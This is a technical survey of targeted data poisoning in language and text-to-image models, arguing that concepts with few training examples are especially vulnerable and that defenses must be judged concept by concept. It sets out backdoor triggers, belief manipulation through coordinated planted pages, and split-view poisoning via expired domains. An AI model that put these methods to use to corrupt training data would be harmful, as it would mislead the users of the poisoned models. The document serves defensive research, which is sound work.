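# Defending Rare Concepts Against Targeted Data Poisoning in Generative Models

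## Rare concepts and targeted poisoning

Data poisoning means planting false or misleading examples in a machine-learning model's training data. The generative models discussed here are language models, which write text, and text-to-image models, which make pictures from written prompts. Developers train both kinds on more material from the public web than any staff could read, so anyone who can publish a web page might get text or images into the next training set. In *targeted* poisoning, the attacker wants the model to behave wrongly on one chosen subject or prompt and normally on everything else, so a poisoned model can still pass general tests of quality.

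A large training set doesn't protect a single rare subject from poisoning, because a model learns what a particular lighthouse looks like mostly from pictures of that lighthouse, and there may be only forty of them. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the common assumption at the time that corrupting a model with hundreds of millions of training images would take millions of poisoned ones, more than an ordinary attacker could supply. That may be right about the model's average behavior.

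### From web page to training set

An attacker's document has to pass through the same series of stages as any other document before it reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts from this process.

The process starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Text extraction software then removed each page's code and kept the readable text, which gave the team 252.6 billion documents. The team used simple rules to filter out pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and anything not in English. About 38.8 billion documents were left.

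Deduplication removed three quarters of those. Removing exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool, left 12.8 billion documents. A second pass searched for near-duplicates, documents that share most of their text, and kept only the most recently crawled member of each cluster. A third pass cut long repeated passages. Classifiers then sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 broad topics and, within each topic, 20 quality bands. The team then decided how much to draw from each part of this pool and from other sources, such as code, academic papers and Wikipedia, and allowed some good material to repeat several times. The final mix held 3.87 billion documents, or 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models can need much more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam, a model from the company Reflection.

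Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole data mix. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, mostly conversations, to turn it into a usable assistant.

Each training example for a text-to-image model is an image paired with the text that came with it on the web page. Shan and colleagues describe datasets of 500 million to 5 billion pairs, from which the collectors typically removed only those with missing text or with text that an automated model scored as a poor match for the image.

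The Olmo pipeline's finest division by subject is its list of 24 topics. If the number of documents about one dentist rose from 12 to 300 between two crawls, none of these stages would detect that specific increase.

### Concept sparsity

A *concept* here is anything you can ask a model about or ask it to depict, such as a person, an object, an art style, or a fact. Concept sparsity means that most concepts have few training examples, no matter how large the whole dataset is.

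Shan and colleagues measured how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million image-text pairs that was then the most popular open dataset for training text-to-image models. The texts contain 22,833 valid English words, and the team treated every noun among them as a concept. They first counted explicit mentions and found that more than 92% of the concepts were each named in the text of fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%).

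Explicit mentions understate what a model has to learn from, since pictures captioned "puppy" also teach it something about dogs. So the team made a second count by meaning. They used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that turns words into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and treated two concepts as related if the distance between their points fell below a threshold that they had set from pairs of synonyms. On this count, more than 92% of concepts each had links to less than 0.2% of the images, or 1.2 million. Five of the ten sample words they list show how uneven the picture is (the numbers of images follow from the percentages):

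| Concept | Share of images that mention it | Share including related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% (1.3 million) | 1.69% (10 million) |
| portrait | 0.17% (1.0 million) | 3.28% (20 million) |
| dragon | 0.049% (290,000) | 0.104% (620,000) |
| neon | 0.024% (140,000) | 0.93% (5.6 million) |
| alien | 0.0087% (52,000) | 0.012% (72,000) |

Counting related words as well as the word itself raises the frequency of "neon" nearly 40-fold but barely changes that of "alien". When Shan and colleagues attacked 15 object concepts of varying sparsity, the sparser ones were easier to poison, and the count that included related words predicted vulnerability better than the count of the word alone.

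A quarter of a million images is not obviously "few", though. The survey covers only single dictionary nouns, which leaves out nearly all living people, small products and local places. Given the long tail in the data, such subjects very plausibly have dozens of examples rather than hundreds of thousands, but Shan and colleagues did not count them.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is the number of documents that contain a given fact. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages. They counted the documents in OLMo-7B's training corpus that contain both a fact's subject and its object, such as France and Paris, then queried checkpoints from successive points in training. At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency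 and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

For English, the cutoff that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents, and a rule based on it correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact 82% of the time. This cutoff is a poor basis for defining "rare". The model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so a rule that always predicted success would have done nearly as well. The correlation is the sounder result, though it describes groups of facts with similar frequencies better than individual facts.

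Other work supports this, with qualifications. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a model's accuracy on questions depends strongly on how many training documents contain the relevant entity. However, *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities instead of matching strings of letters, concludes that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears in training may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that the model recalled some facts that were rare in languages such as Catalan, mostly because the same facts were common in English. These findings concern how well a model knows something. Showing that weak knowledge is also easy to overwrite requires evidence from poisoning experiments.

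### The local poison share

Suppose that a training set contains *c* honest examples about a concept, the clean count, and that an attacker adds *p* planted ones, the poison count. The local poison share is then

p / (p + c)

that is, the planted fraction of the examples about this one concept. The more familiar figure, the planted fraction of the whole dataset, can be tiny while the local share is close to one.

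In a corpus of one billion documents, 250 planted documents make up 0.000025% of the total. If the target is an entity with 50 clean documents, the local poison share is 250/300, or 83%. For an entity with 100,000 clean documents, it is 250/100,250, or about 0.25%, and the attacker would need 500,000 planted documents to reach 83%. Doubling the corpus with text on other subjects halves the poisoned share of the whole corpus but doesn't change the local shares.

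The share alone does not predict what the model will do. Planted examples can influence the model more than honest ones, which tend to be noisy and inconsistent with each other. Examples of related concepts also lend support that a count of exact mentions misses. Counts need to come from the final mix, because a planted document that a filter removes adds nothing to *p*, while one that the mixing stage repeats four times in effect counts four times.

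### Nightshade and the hundred images

*Nightshade* shows that a small amount of poisoned data could corrupt an image model's output for a chosen prompt. The results date from 2023 and early 2024 and concern the models of that time.

Shan and colleagues first tested a crude version of the attack on 121 concepts, both objects and art styles. In this version, the attacker publishes pictures of one thing with captions naming another, such as cats labelled as dogs. They trained one of their models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. With 500 mislabelled images, that model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time according to an automated classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the rates were 92% and 98%.

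Mislabelled pictures are easy to spot. Nightshade, the refined attack, uses pictures that still appear to match their captions, but with small pixel changes that make a model process them as something else. Because the samples are consistent with one another, the attack needs far fewer of them, and about 50 gave success rates of 70 to 80%. For Stable Diffusion XL, one of the leading open models of 2023, the success rate, as measured by the classifier, was 85% with 100 samples and 96% with 200. Clean models drew the wrong thing less than 8% of the time.

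The damage also spread to related concepts. After an attack with 100 samples on one concept, the model failed on the most closely related concepts 76% of the time and on the most distant ones about 5% of the time, which is no worse than a clean model. A user cannot avoid the damage to "dog" by asking for a "husky" instead. Shan and colleagues tried frequency monitoring and several sample filters against the attack, with little success.

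These numbers need some care because the targets were common concepts, such as dogs, cars and cubism. Three of the four models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images, so 100 planted images give a local poison share of about 0.01%. But the size of the original dataset gave less protection than this suggests, because the poison arrived during an update, in which the developer trains an existing model further on new data, here 100,000 pairs. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of images, the figure that Shan and colleagues give, the update contained about 100 clean dog images, and the local share within it was closer to half.

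For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues varied the number of clean images related to the concept. The number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the clean count and averaged about 2% of it. This is the most direct evidence for images that the clean count protects a concept. The ratio shouldn't be extrapolated to a subject with only 50 clean images, where it would imply that one poisoned image is enough, because the concepts they tested had far more clean images. Still, it is fairly clear that concepts with fewer clean images take fewer poisoned images to attack.

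### 250 documents at every size

The central experiment on language models is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which is trained on more data, would take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the dataset grew.

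The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Each document had ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, so a model with the backdoor produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise.

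They measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the outcome was similar.

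The result has two limits. First, the behavior is simple, chosen because it can be measured in a model fresh from pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. Second, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, practically none of it contained the trigger. The planted documents therefore made up nearly 100% of the evidence about the trigger (its local poison share) at every scale, and a larger corpus added no competing evidence. We would expect this result from concept sparsity, and it does not show that 250 documents can change what a model has learned about a famous company.

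### Backdoors and belief manipulation

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studies three backdoor attacks, which rely on a trigger, and one attack that doesn't, belief manipulation. Belief manipulation makes the model assert or favor a chosen claim about an entity, regardless of who asks. The paper's examples include a preference for HP printers over Epson ones and the false belief that California is larger than Texas.

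The distinction matters for defense because the two attacks compete with different amounts of honest text. An attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that almost nobody else has ever written, so no honest documents counteract it. An attacker who wants a model to say that a certain clinic has lost its license has to compete with whatever honest documents about the clinic exist. There may be a great deal of such text about a well-known target, but so little about an obscure one that the attack begins to resemble a backdoor, except that ordinary users will trigger it with ordinary questions.

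It is less clear how much poisoned data is needed to manipulate a model's beliefs than to install a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million, were poisoned. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and tested the models on questions they had not seen. The poisoned models consistently favored the planted answers, even after post-training. The attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 420,000 of Souly and colleagues, but the team searched for the smallest sufficient amount only for a gibberish backdoor, not for belief manipulation.

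Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested lower doses in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted short passages that favor one of two competitors (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) in the pretraining data of models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Then they measured how often a model gives the favored name a higher probability than its rival in otherwise identical sentences. A clean model of the largest size did so 52.5% of the time. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, or roughly 520,000 tokens for that model, the figure rose to 63.7%, and with 0.1% it rose to 71.5%. So a dose about the size of the one in the backdoor experiment does shift a belief, but the model still often favors the rival.

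Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift shrank to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, depending on the dose. A shift that small is weak evidence that any effect remained, because the scores are based on 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies. Smaller models kept more of the shift. It is unknown whether fine-tuning would weaken a belief about an obscure entity in the same way.

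All six of those names belong to large companies that are widely covered on the web. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues varied the number of honest documents about the target, so for language models the claim that rare entities are easier to poison is inferred from how models learn facts and from the image experiments. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports a result that suggests the opposite. It examines trigger-free poisoning during continued pretraining, the further training of a finished model on new text, and finds that beliefs about concrete, frequent facts shifted more than beliefs about specialized or time-specific ones under the same exposure. A possible explanation is that a model's confidence in a less familiar fact is already low and cannot fall much further, so the measured shift is small even where the final answer is wrong. Or rarity may protect in some way that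 the simple arithmetic doesn't capture. An experiment that holds *p* fixed and varies *c* for real entities would help distinguish these explanations.

A defender has to decide before that experiment has been run. If a concept has 50 honest documents and an attacker plants 250, only a sixth of the documents about it are honest, however clean the rest of the corpus is. Some defenses may lower *p*, and others may raise *c* or give less weight to documents from doubtful sources. Some are frequency-aware, meaning that their decisions depend on how many examples a concept has or normally has. Which of these defenses lower the risk for concepts with few examples?

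## Why protecting the average does not protect the rare concept

Developers usually judge training data, and the defenses that clean it, by the model's average performance. One standard measure is held-out loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, averaged over a large sample. Suppose a clinic appears in 60 of a billion documents. If poisoning doubled the model's loss on all 60, the average over the whole corpus would rise by about 0.000006%, too little to distinguish from noise.

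The attacker benefits from the same arithmetic during training. Training pushes a model towards a low average loss, and a model that is wrong about one clinic has almost the same average loss as a model that is right about it. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found that attacks needed fewer poisoned examples when this difference in loss was small. They attacked many small groups within synthetic datasets and within Adult, a standard benchmark of personal records, and for each group compared the loss on clean data of an ordinary model and a model that gets the group wrong. They tested only linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, so the finding is suggestive at best for generative models.

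### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison even the best defense can withstand. If the most data-efficient learning method needs at least *n* clean examples to answer a given question correctly, the paper conjectures that no defense trained on *N* examples can ensure the right answer when more than about *N/n* of them are poisoned, up to an unspecified constant factor. With *N/n* poisoned examples, a random sample of *n* contains one on average, so even the minimum needed for learning can't be expected to be clean.

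The formal version of the conjecture considers one input at a time. For an input with a correct answer, *n* is the size of the smallest training set from which some learner gives that answer with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set size *N*, an attacker who makes on the order of *N/n* changes on average can reduce the probability of the correct answer to that of a random guess. Wang and colleagues preferred this version because some inputs take more data to learn than others (a handwritten 1 is easier to recognize than an 8). Treating inputs separately makes the conjecture useful for rare concepts, since a single lethal dose for a whole dataset would be another average.

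The attacker in this theory knows the distribution of the clean data and can both remove and insert examples. Someone who publishes web pages can usually only insert them, but this need not increase the number of changes required, because the theory counts each insertion and each removal as one change. If there are 60 honest documents and an attacker wants as many false ones, replacing 30 honest documents takes 60 changes (30 removals and 30 insertions), the same as adding 60 false ones.

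Now apply the conjecture to one concept. Let *q* be the fraction of the clean data that is about the concept, and suppose that the best learner needs *m* relevant examples. A random sample has to contain about *m/q* examples before *m* of them are relevant, so *n* is about *m/q*. The tolerance is then

N/n ≈ qN/m = c/m

because *qN* is simply the clean count *c*. The size of the whole training set has dropped out. If *m* is 20, a concept with 60 clean examples tolerates about 3 poisoned ones, and a concept with 60,000 tolerates about 3,000. A defender can raise the tolerance only by finding more honest examples or by using a method that learns from fewer of them.

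Only the ratio between 3 and 3,000 means much, since the constant factor is unknown and the 20 is an assumption. The formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose that 64% of the honest documents about a clinic give its correct owner and the rest repeat an old mistake. A majority vote among 20 of these documents is right about nine times in ten, so *m* is roughly 20. But about 38 of all 60 documents are right and 22 are wrong, so an attacker needs about 17 planted documents to overturn the majority, not 3. This gap widens as the honest documents get noisier. For evidence of this kind, *c/m* is a cautious guess, and a defense may withstand more planted documents.

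### What is proved

Wang and colleagues proved their scaling rule only for a few simplified classification tasks. In one, inputs and labels match one to one, and the learner has to find which label belongs to which input. In another, each class is a round cloud of points. The task closest to isolated facts is "instance memorization", in which each input has its own label and no label gives any information about another, as in a phone directory. If the directory has 1,000 equally common entries, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to be likely to see a given entry. An attacker who changes on the order of one thousandth of the training set can defeat any learner on that entry. Clean copies of the entry also make up one thousandth of the training set, so this is the case where *m* is 1 and the tolerance is about *c*.

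The rule is a conjecture beyond such tasks, and applying it to generative models extrapolates further. A language model writes free text instead of picking a label from a list. Its facts are also not independent, because what it learns about one clinic can draw on what it has learned about others.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved related bounds for two-class problems in general. Their attacker sees the training set and the test question, then alters up to a fraction *η* of the examples. The bounds depend on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the permitted classifiers can label in every combination. If some permitted classifier fits the data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee grows in proportion to *dη*, a result they credit to Hanneke and colleagues (2022). If no permitted classifier is perfect,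 the unavoidable extra error grows as the square root of *dη*, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst-case results, and for a large neural network *d* is so big that the bounds would allow any error rate.

To see the reasoning behind the bounds, suppose the training data contains equally many tosses of *d* coins with different biases, and a learner has to predict one of them. An attacker who can poison a fraction *η* of the dataset uses the whole budget on that coin and so controls about *ηd* of its tosses. With 1,000 coins, a budget of 0.05% of the dataset is enough to corrupt half the evidence about the target. This fraction of corrupted evidence is the local poison share, and in this setting its effect can be proved.

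Chornomaz and colleagues also explain that this simple argument fails if the biases of the coins are related, because the learner can then infer something about the target from the other coins, which the attacker has not touched. They repair the proof by drawing the biases independently. Real concepts are related, so clean examples of similar things may give a rare concept some protection that *c/m* leaves out. The amount of protection probably depends on the claim. A thousand accurate pages about other clinics will help a model learn what clinics do, but they provide no evidence about whether this one has lost its license.

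### Deep Partition Aggregation

If the conjecture is right, an existing defense, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, is within a constant factor of the best possible. It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, to assign every training example to one of *k* parts. The developer trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on each question, and the answer with the most votes wins.

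An inserted or removed example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. This gives a certificate, which guarantees that the answer will stay the same up to a certain number of changes. Suppose that 38 of 50 models vote for one answer and 12 for another. Each model that switches sides reduces the 26-vote lead by two, so the attacker needs at least 13 changes to produce a tie. The certified tolerance is 12 changes, or 13 if the tie-breaking rule favors the original answer. In general, the tolerance is half the winner's lead, with a small correction for ties.

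Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, splitting the training data into between 50 and 500 parts. Training each model on automatically varied copies of the images let it reach the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. The data could then be split into more parts, which gave more voters. The certified tolerance roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy. Lowering *m* therefore helps when there are plenty of examples to divide, as in CIFAR-10, where one fiftieth of the data still contains about 100 pictures of each class.

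A rare concept doesn't have enough examples to divide. If 40 relevant documents fall at random into 50 parts, about 22 parts will get none, 18 will get exactly one, and 10 will get two or more. If a model needs 20 documents to learn the fact, none of the 50 models will learn it. Even if one document were enough, about 22 models would vote without having seen one. The certificate doesn't help, because it guarantees only that the vote's result won't change, not that it is true.

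An attacker with 250 documents would put about five in each of the 50 parts, and probably every part would contain at least one. With 50 voters, the method can certify robustness to at most 25 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. To certify a tolerance of 250, a developer would need at least 500 parts, and more than 90% of them would contain nothing about the concept. Putting every document about the concept into the same part wouldn't help, because only one model would learn the concept, and it would have a single vote and train on all the planted documents. For a concept with 60,000 documents, each of 50 models gets about 1,200, and the vote works as intended. Deep Partition Aggregation would therefore protect common concepts but not rare ones. Training 50 language models would also be expensive, and it is difficult to hold a vote on free text.

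### An impossibility result for small groups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger negative result for a narrower class of learners. The paper studies targeted poisoning of a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs within a larger dataset.

Their Theorem 7.1 concerns a dataset of *N* examples drawn from *K* separate groups. It assumes that the learner is *locally dependent*, meaning that its decision about a group depends only on the labels of the training examples from that group. There is always an attack of at most *N/K* inserted examples after which any such learner has less than an even chance of returning the same classifier as before. A second bound shows that if the smallest group makes up a fraction *q* of the data, an attack of fewer than 2*qN* examples is enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*qN*/2). For 1,000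 examples in five groups, the first bound means that an attack needs at most 200 examples. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, the second bound lowers this to fewer than 20, with a probability of at least 99.3%.

In the proof, the attacker copies every example in the smallest group and inserts the copies with the opposite label. The group then has equal numbers of honest and false labels. The data would be identical if the false labels were the honest ones, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. For a concept with 60 honest documents, 60 planted ones would be enough. The attacker only inserts examples, which anyone who publishes web pages can do. A better algorithm would not help if it used only those labels.

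Jagielski and colleagues point out two ways around their theorem. The first is that a real model may not make one decision for a whole group. In their experiments on images, text and tables, no group fell to zero accuracy, even when planted examples outnumbered clean ones two to one. Accuracy on some groups still fell sharply. In a dataset of face photographs, 29 planted examples lowered accuracy on one group by 50 percentage points.

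Human input is the second way around the theorem, which covers only purely algorithmic defenses. A diverse and carefully annotated set of test examples could reveal an attack, but someone has to know in advance which groups to include. Other outside information, such as the publishers and dates of the documents, should work in the same way, because it may not be symmetrical between the honest and the false account as the labels are. Outlier filters, which look for the difference within the training examples, gave uneven results in the experiments.

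### Larger models and smaller groups

The theorem matters for generative models only if large neural networks are locally dependent to some degree. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fragile Giants* that they are, and that the dependence grows with model size. A model with more parameters can memorize more of the rare examples in its training data, so it can fit a small group separately instead of applying the general pattern to it.

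The study covers 1,626 poisoning experiments on the Adult dataset, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. Each experiment flipped the labels of some examples in the target group, and in the stronger attacks the false labels outnumbered the correct ones two to one. At that strength, the largest model's average loss of accuracy on the target groups was 89% greater than the smallest model's on Adult, 45% greater on the comments and 22% greater on the photographs. In one group of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

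This is evidence that larger models were more vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to local dependence, but they did not measure it. Their models were small classifiers, far smaller than any current language model. Size made little difference in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, although the larger models also trained on more clean text.

They also found that the smallest groups were the hardest to poison, which goes against the simple account of the local poison share. These groups lost an average of about 4 points of accuracy for the comments and 9 for the photographs, even though the false labels made up the same share of the examples in every group. A high local share is evidently not enough. The attacker also seems to need some minimum number of examples before a model will learn the false pattern rather than treat it as a few exceptions.

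This does not make rare concepts safe, because these experiments scaled the number of poisoned examples to the size of the group. Poisoning two thirds of a 12-example group takes only eight examples. A real attacker has no reason to stop at eight, since 250 false pages about a local dentist are no harder to write than 250 about a car company.

The experiments also suggest that some groups are easier to isolate than others. For groups that made up about 3% of the training data, the largest loss of accuracy was about 80 points on Adult, where attributes such as gender and education are columns in a table. It was about 35 points on the comments, where certain words mark the group, and about 25 on the photographs, where the model must infer hair color or age from the pixels. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that explicit features make a group easier to target. If so, a named person or product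 is easy to target, because nearly every document about them contains the same name.

### The cost of cutting off extremes

One general defense against poisoning is to limit the influence of any extreme example. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) calculated the downside of this defense in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly.

In this model, a learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about only one of them. The probability that a clean example's signal is stronger than *u* is *u* to the power −*s*, so when *s* is small, a good part of the information comes from a few very strong examples. The defender caps every signal at *τ*. Lowering *τ* reduces the influence of each poisoned example but discards more true information from the rare strong examples, so the best *τ* balances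 the harm from poisoning against the loss of information.

How well the defender can do depends on the amount of clean data for each quantity:

- With ample clean data, every quantity receives some poison, but many honest examples dilute it. At a poison rate of *ε*, the shift in each estimate is proportional to *ετ*. With the best choice of *τ*, the total damage scales as *ε* to the power 2 − 2/*s*.
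- With only a few clean examples per quantity, most quantities receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the honest ones where it lands. The squared error there is proportional to *τ*², and the total damage at the best *τ* scales as *ε* to the power *s*/(*s* + 2).

When *s* is 2 and data is ample, the damage is proportional to *ε*, so a defender who removes 99% of the poison reduces the damage to a hundredth. With few clean examples, the damage is proportional to the square root of *ε*, so the same removal reduces it only to a tenth. Scarce data is more fragile than ample data when *s* is above about 1.24, but the order reverses at lower values, where the data is more uneven.

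This model is an analogy for rare concepts. All its quantities are equally common, and its "rare" examples are those with unusually strong signals, not those about unusual subjects. The case with few clean examples is a closer match. In that case, a small total error consists of a large error on a few quantities and none on the rest, which the average conceals. A defender who picks the *τ* with the lowest average error therefore accepts those large errors.

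Halder and colleagues also trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much this raised perplexity on ordinary clean text. This measure is again an average, so it does not show whether a targeted attack succeeded. They also used higher poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do. To link these experiments to the solvable model, they hypothesize that limited training time acts like the cutoff *τ*, but they leave this as an open question.

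### Coherent and random falsehood

Training might favor the truth without any defense, since honest accounts agree with one another and errors tend to be scattered. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with mathematical problems. The main training sets contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The incorrect solutions contained unsystematic errors in the random condition and followed one false rule for each type of problem in the coherent condition.

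The test compares the probability a model gives to the correct solution with the combined probability of every incorrect solution the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of this total.

Against random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, while three smaller models showed no preference for it on these training sets. Against the coherent false rules, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which accounted for most of the shortfall below 50%. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution got 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and stayed within a point of 50% against the coherent rule.

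So training filters random errors only modestly, and it does not filter these coherent errors at all, with one unexplained exception. When a coherent false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution got 55.6%. An earlier version of the work made stronger claims, which Krestnikov has withdrawn. That version compared the correct solution with a single incorrect one, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution the higher probability 87% of the time. The comparison is misleading because random errors take many forms, each with only a small share of the probability, so the correct solution beats each one even if the model has no preference for truth. Later experiments also did not support the idea in the title, that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress.

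The scattering of errors still gives some protection in practice, because users mostly see a model's most probable answers. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get from frequency alone. A coherent falsehood has no such disadvantage, and frequency decides which solution the model prefers. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

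Someone who plants documents about a clinic will naturally make them agree, while the honest pages may contradict each other on small points. With 250 planted pages against 50 honest ones, the share of poisoned pages about the clinic is slightly above the highest share in that experiment. The imbalance may be worse for claims about the clinic's license, because most of the honest pages give only opening hours or directions. People rarely write that a clinic still has its license, so perhaps two or three honest pages mention it.

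The percentages don't transfer to this case, because each false rule in the mathematical experiments appeared in many problems, while a false claim about one clinic is a single statement that the attacker repeats. A test on Wikipedia text is a little closer to the case of a factual claim. Krestnikov replaced names consistently across thousands of paragraphs (every "Paris" became "Tokyo", for example) and mixed in an equal number of original paragraphs. The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases, so they did not filter out this coherent falsehood either. Scattered honest mistakes about a rare subject may partly cancel out, but there is little reason to expect training to correct a planned falsehood. A defense that treats agreement between documents as a sign of truth could even make matters worse, unless it also checks that the documents are independent.

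### Reporting results by frequency band

If tolerance depends on the clean count, tests of a defense should group concepts by clean count and report results for each group. The groups could be concepts with 10 to 99 honest documents, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999, and 10,000 or more. The results for each group must include how often the attack still succeeds and what share of the honest documents the defense removes.

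Suppose attackers plant 250 false documents about each of two targets, a clinic with 50 genuine documents and a company with 100,000. A filter removes 90% of the planted documents for each target. It also removes 25 of the clinic's genuine documents, perhaps because they look as unusual as the false ones, and 100 of the company's. Across both targets, the filter has removed 90% of the poison and only 0.12% of the clean data, which looks excellent. The planted share of documents about the company falls from 0.25% to 0.025%. But the clinic is left with 25 genuine and 25 planted documents, so half of the model's training data about it is false.

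The number of planted documents matters as much as the choice of bands, and a good test would use both fixed and proportional numbers. A fixed number represents an attacker with a fixed budget, while a number proportional to the clean count keeps the planted share of each concept's documents constant. Gupta and colleagues came close to such a test by reporting results by group size, but they tested no defenses and used only proportional doses, which made the smallest groups look safe.

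Rose and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing one dose in advance. They define the difficulty of an attack as the size of the smallest poisoned set that causes errors on at least half of the target group, divided by the size of the clean dataset. For a generative model, the equivalent of that poisoned set would be the smallest number of planted documents that makes half of the answers about a concept wrong. Dividing this number by the size of the whole dataset would bring back the problem of the average, so a better report would give the number itself and its ratio to the number of clean documents about the concept. For example, a defense that raises the number from 100 to 1,000 for famous companies but from 20 to 22 for local clinics does very little to protect the clinics.

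Each band also needs enough concepts to estimate the attack's success rate precisely. If an attack succeeds on half of the concepts in a band, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 concepts and about 3.5 with 200. One training run can cover 200 obscure subjects, since a few hundred planted documents about each is still a tiny addition to a pretraining corpus. The experimenter has to choose unrelated subjects, however, or the poison for one may affect the results for another.

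## Controlling how documents enter the training set

The most direct defense is to keep planted documents out of the training set. To do this, a developer needs *provenance*, the record of where a training example came from, when a crawler collected it and who could have written it. Researchers have mostly studied provenance checks for tampering, in which someone alters or adds to a page that others already trust. Some of these checks work well, but an attacker with an obscure target, such as a small clinic, may not need to tamper, because publishing new pages about the clinic is easier than altering the few that exist.

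### Images that change after a dataset lists them

Many image datasets contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M lists about 400 million addresses, each with the caption that accompanied the image when the maintainers found it. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves, so users download them from the listed addresses, sometimes years later.

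*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, an attack on datasets that are distributed as lists of image addresses. The attacker takes over an address after the maintainers have listed it, so later users download a different image from the one the maintainers saw. The simplest way to do this is to buy an expired domain name. In 2022, expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. For less than $60 a year per dataset, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets studied. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

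The attacker can't add addresses to the list or edit the captions, which gives rare concepts some protection. If a subject has 50 images spread across many unrelated sites, 0.71% of them is less than one image, so there is probably no useful domain for the attacker to buy. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on common labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images on cheap expired domains. For each of ten labels, they replaced 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on the result gave that picture the wrong label in six of the ten cases.

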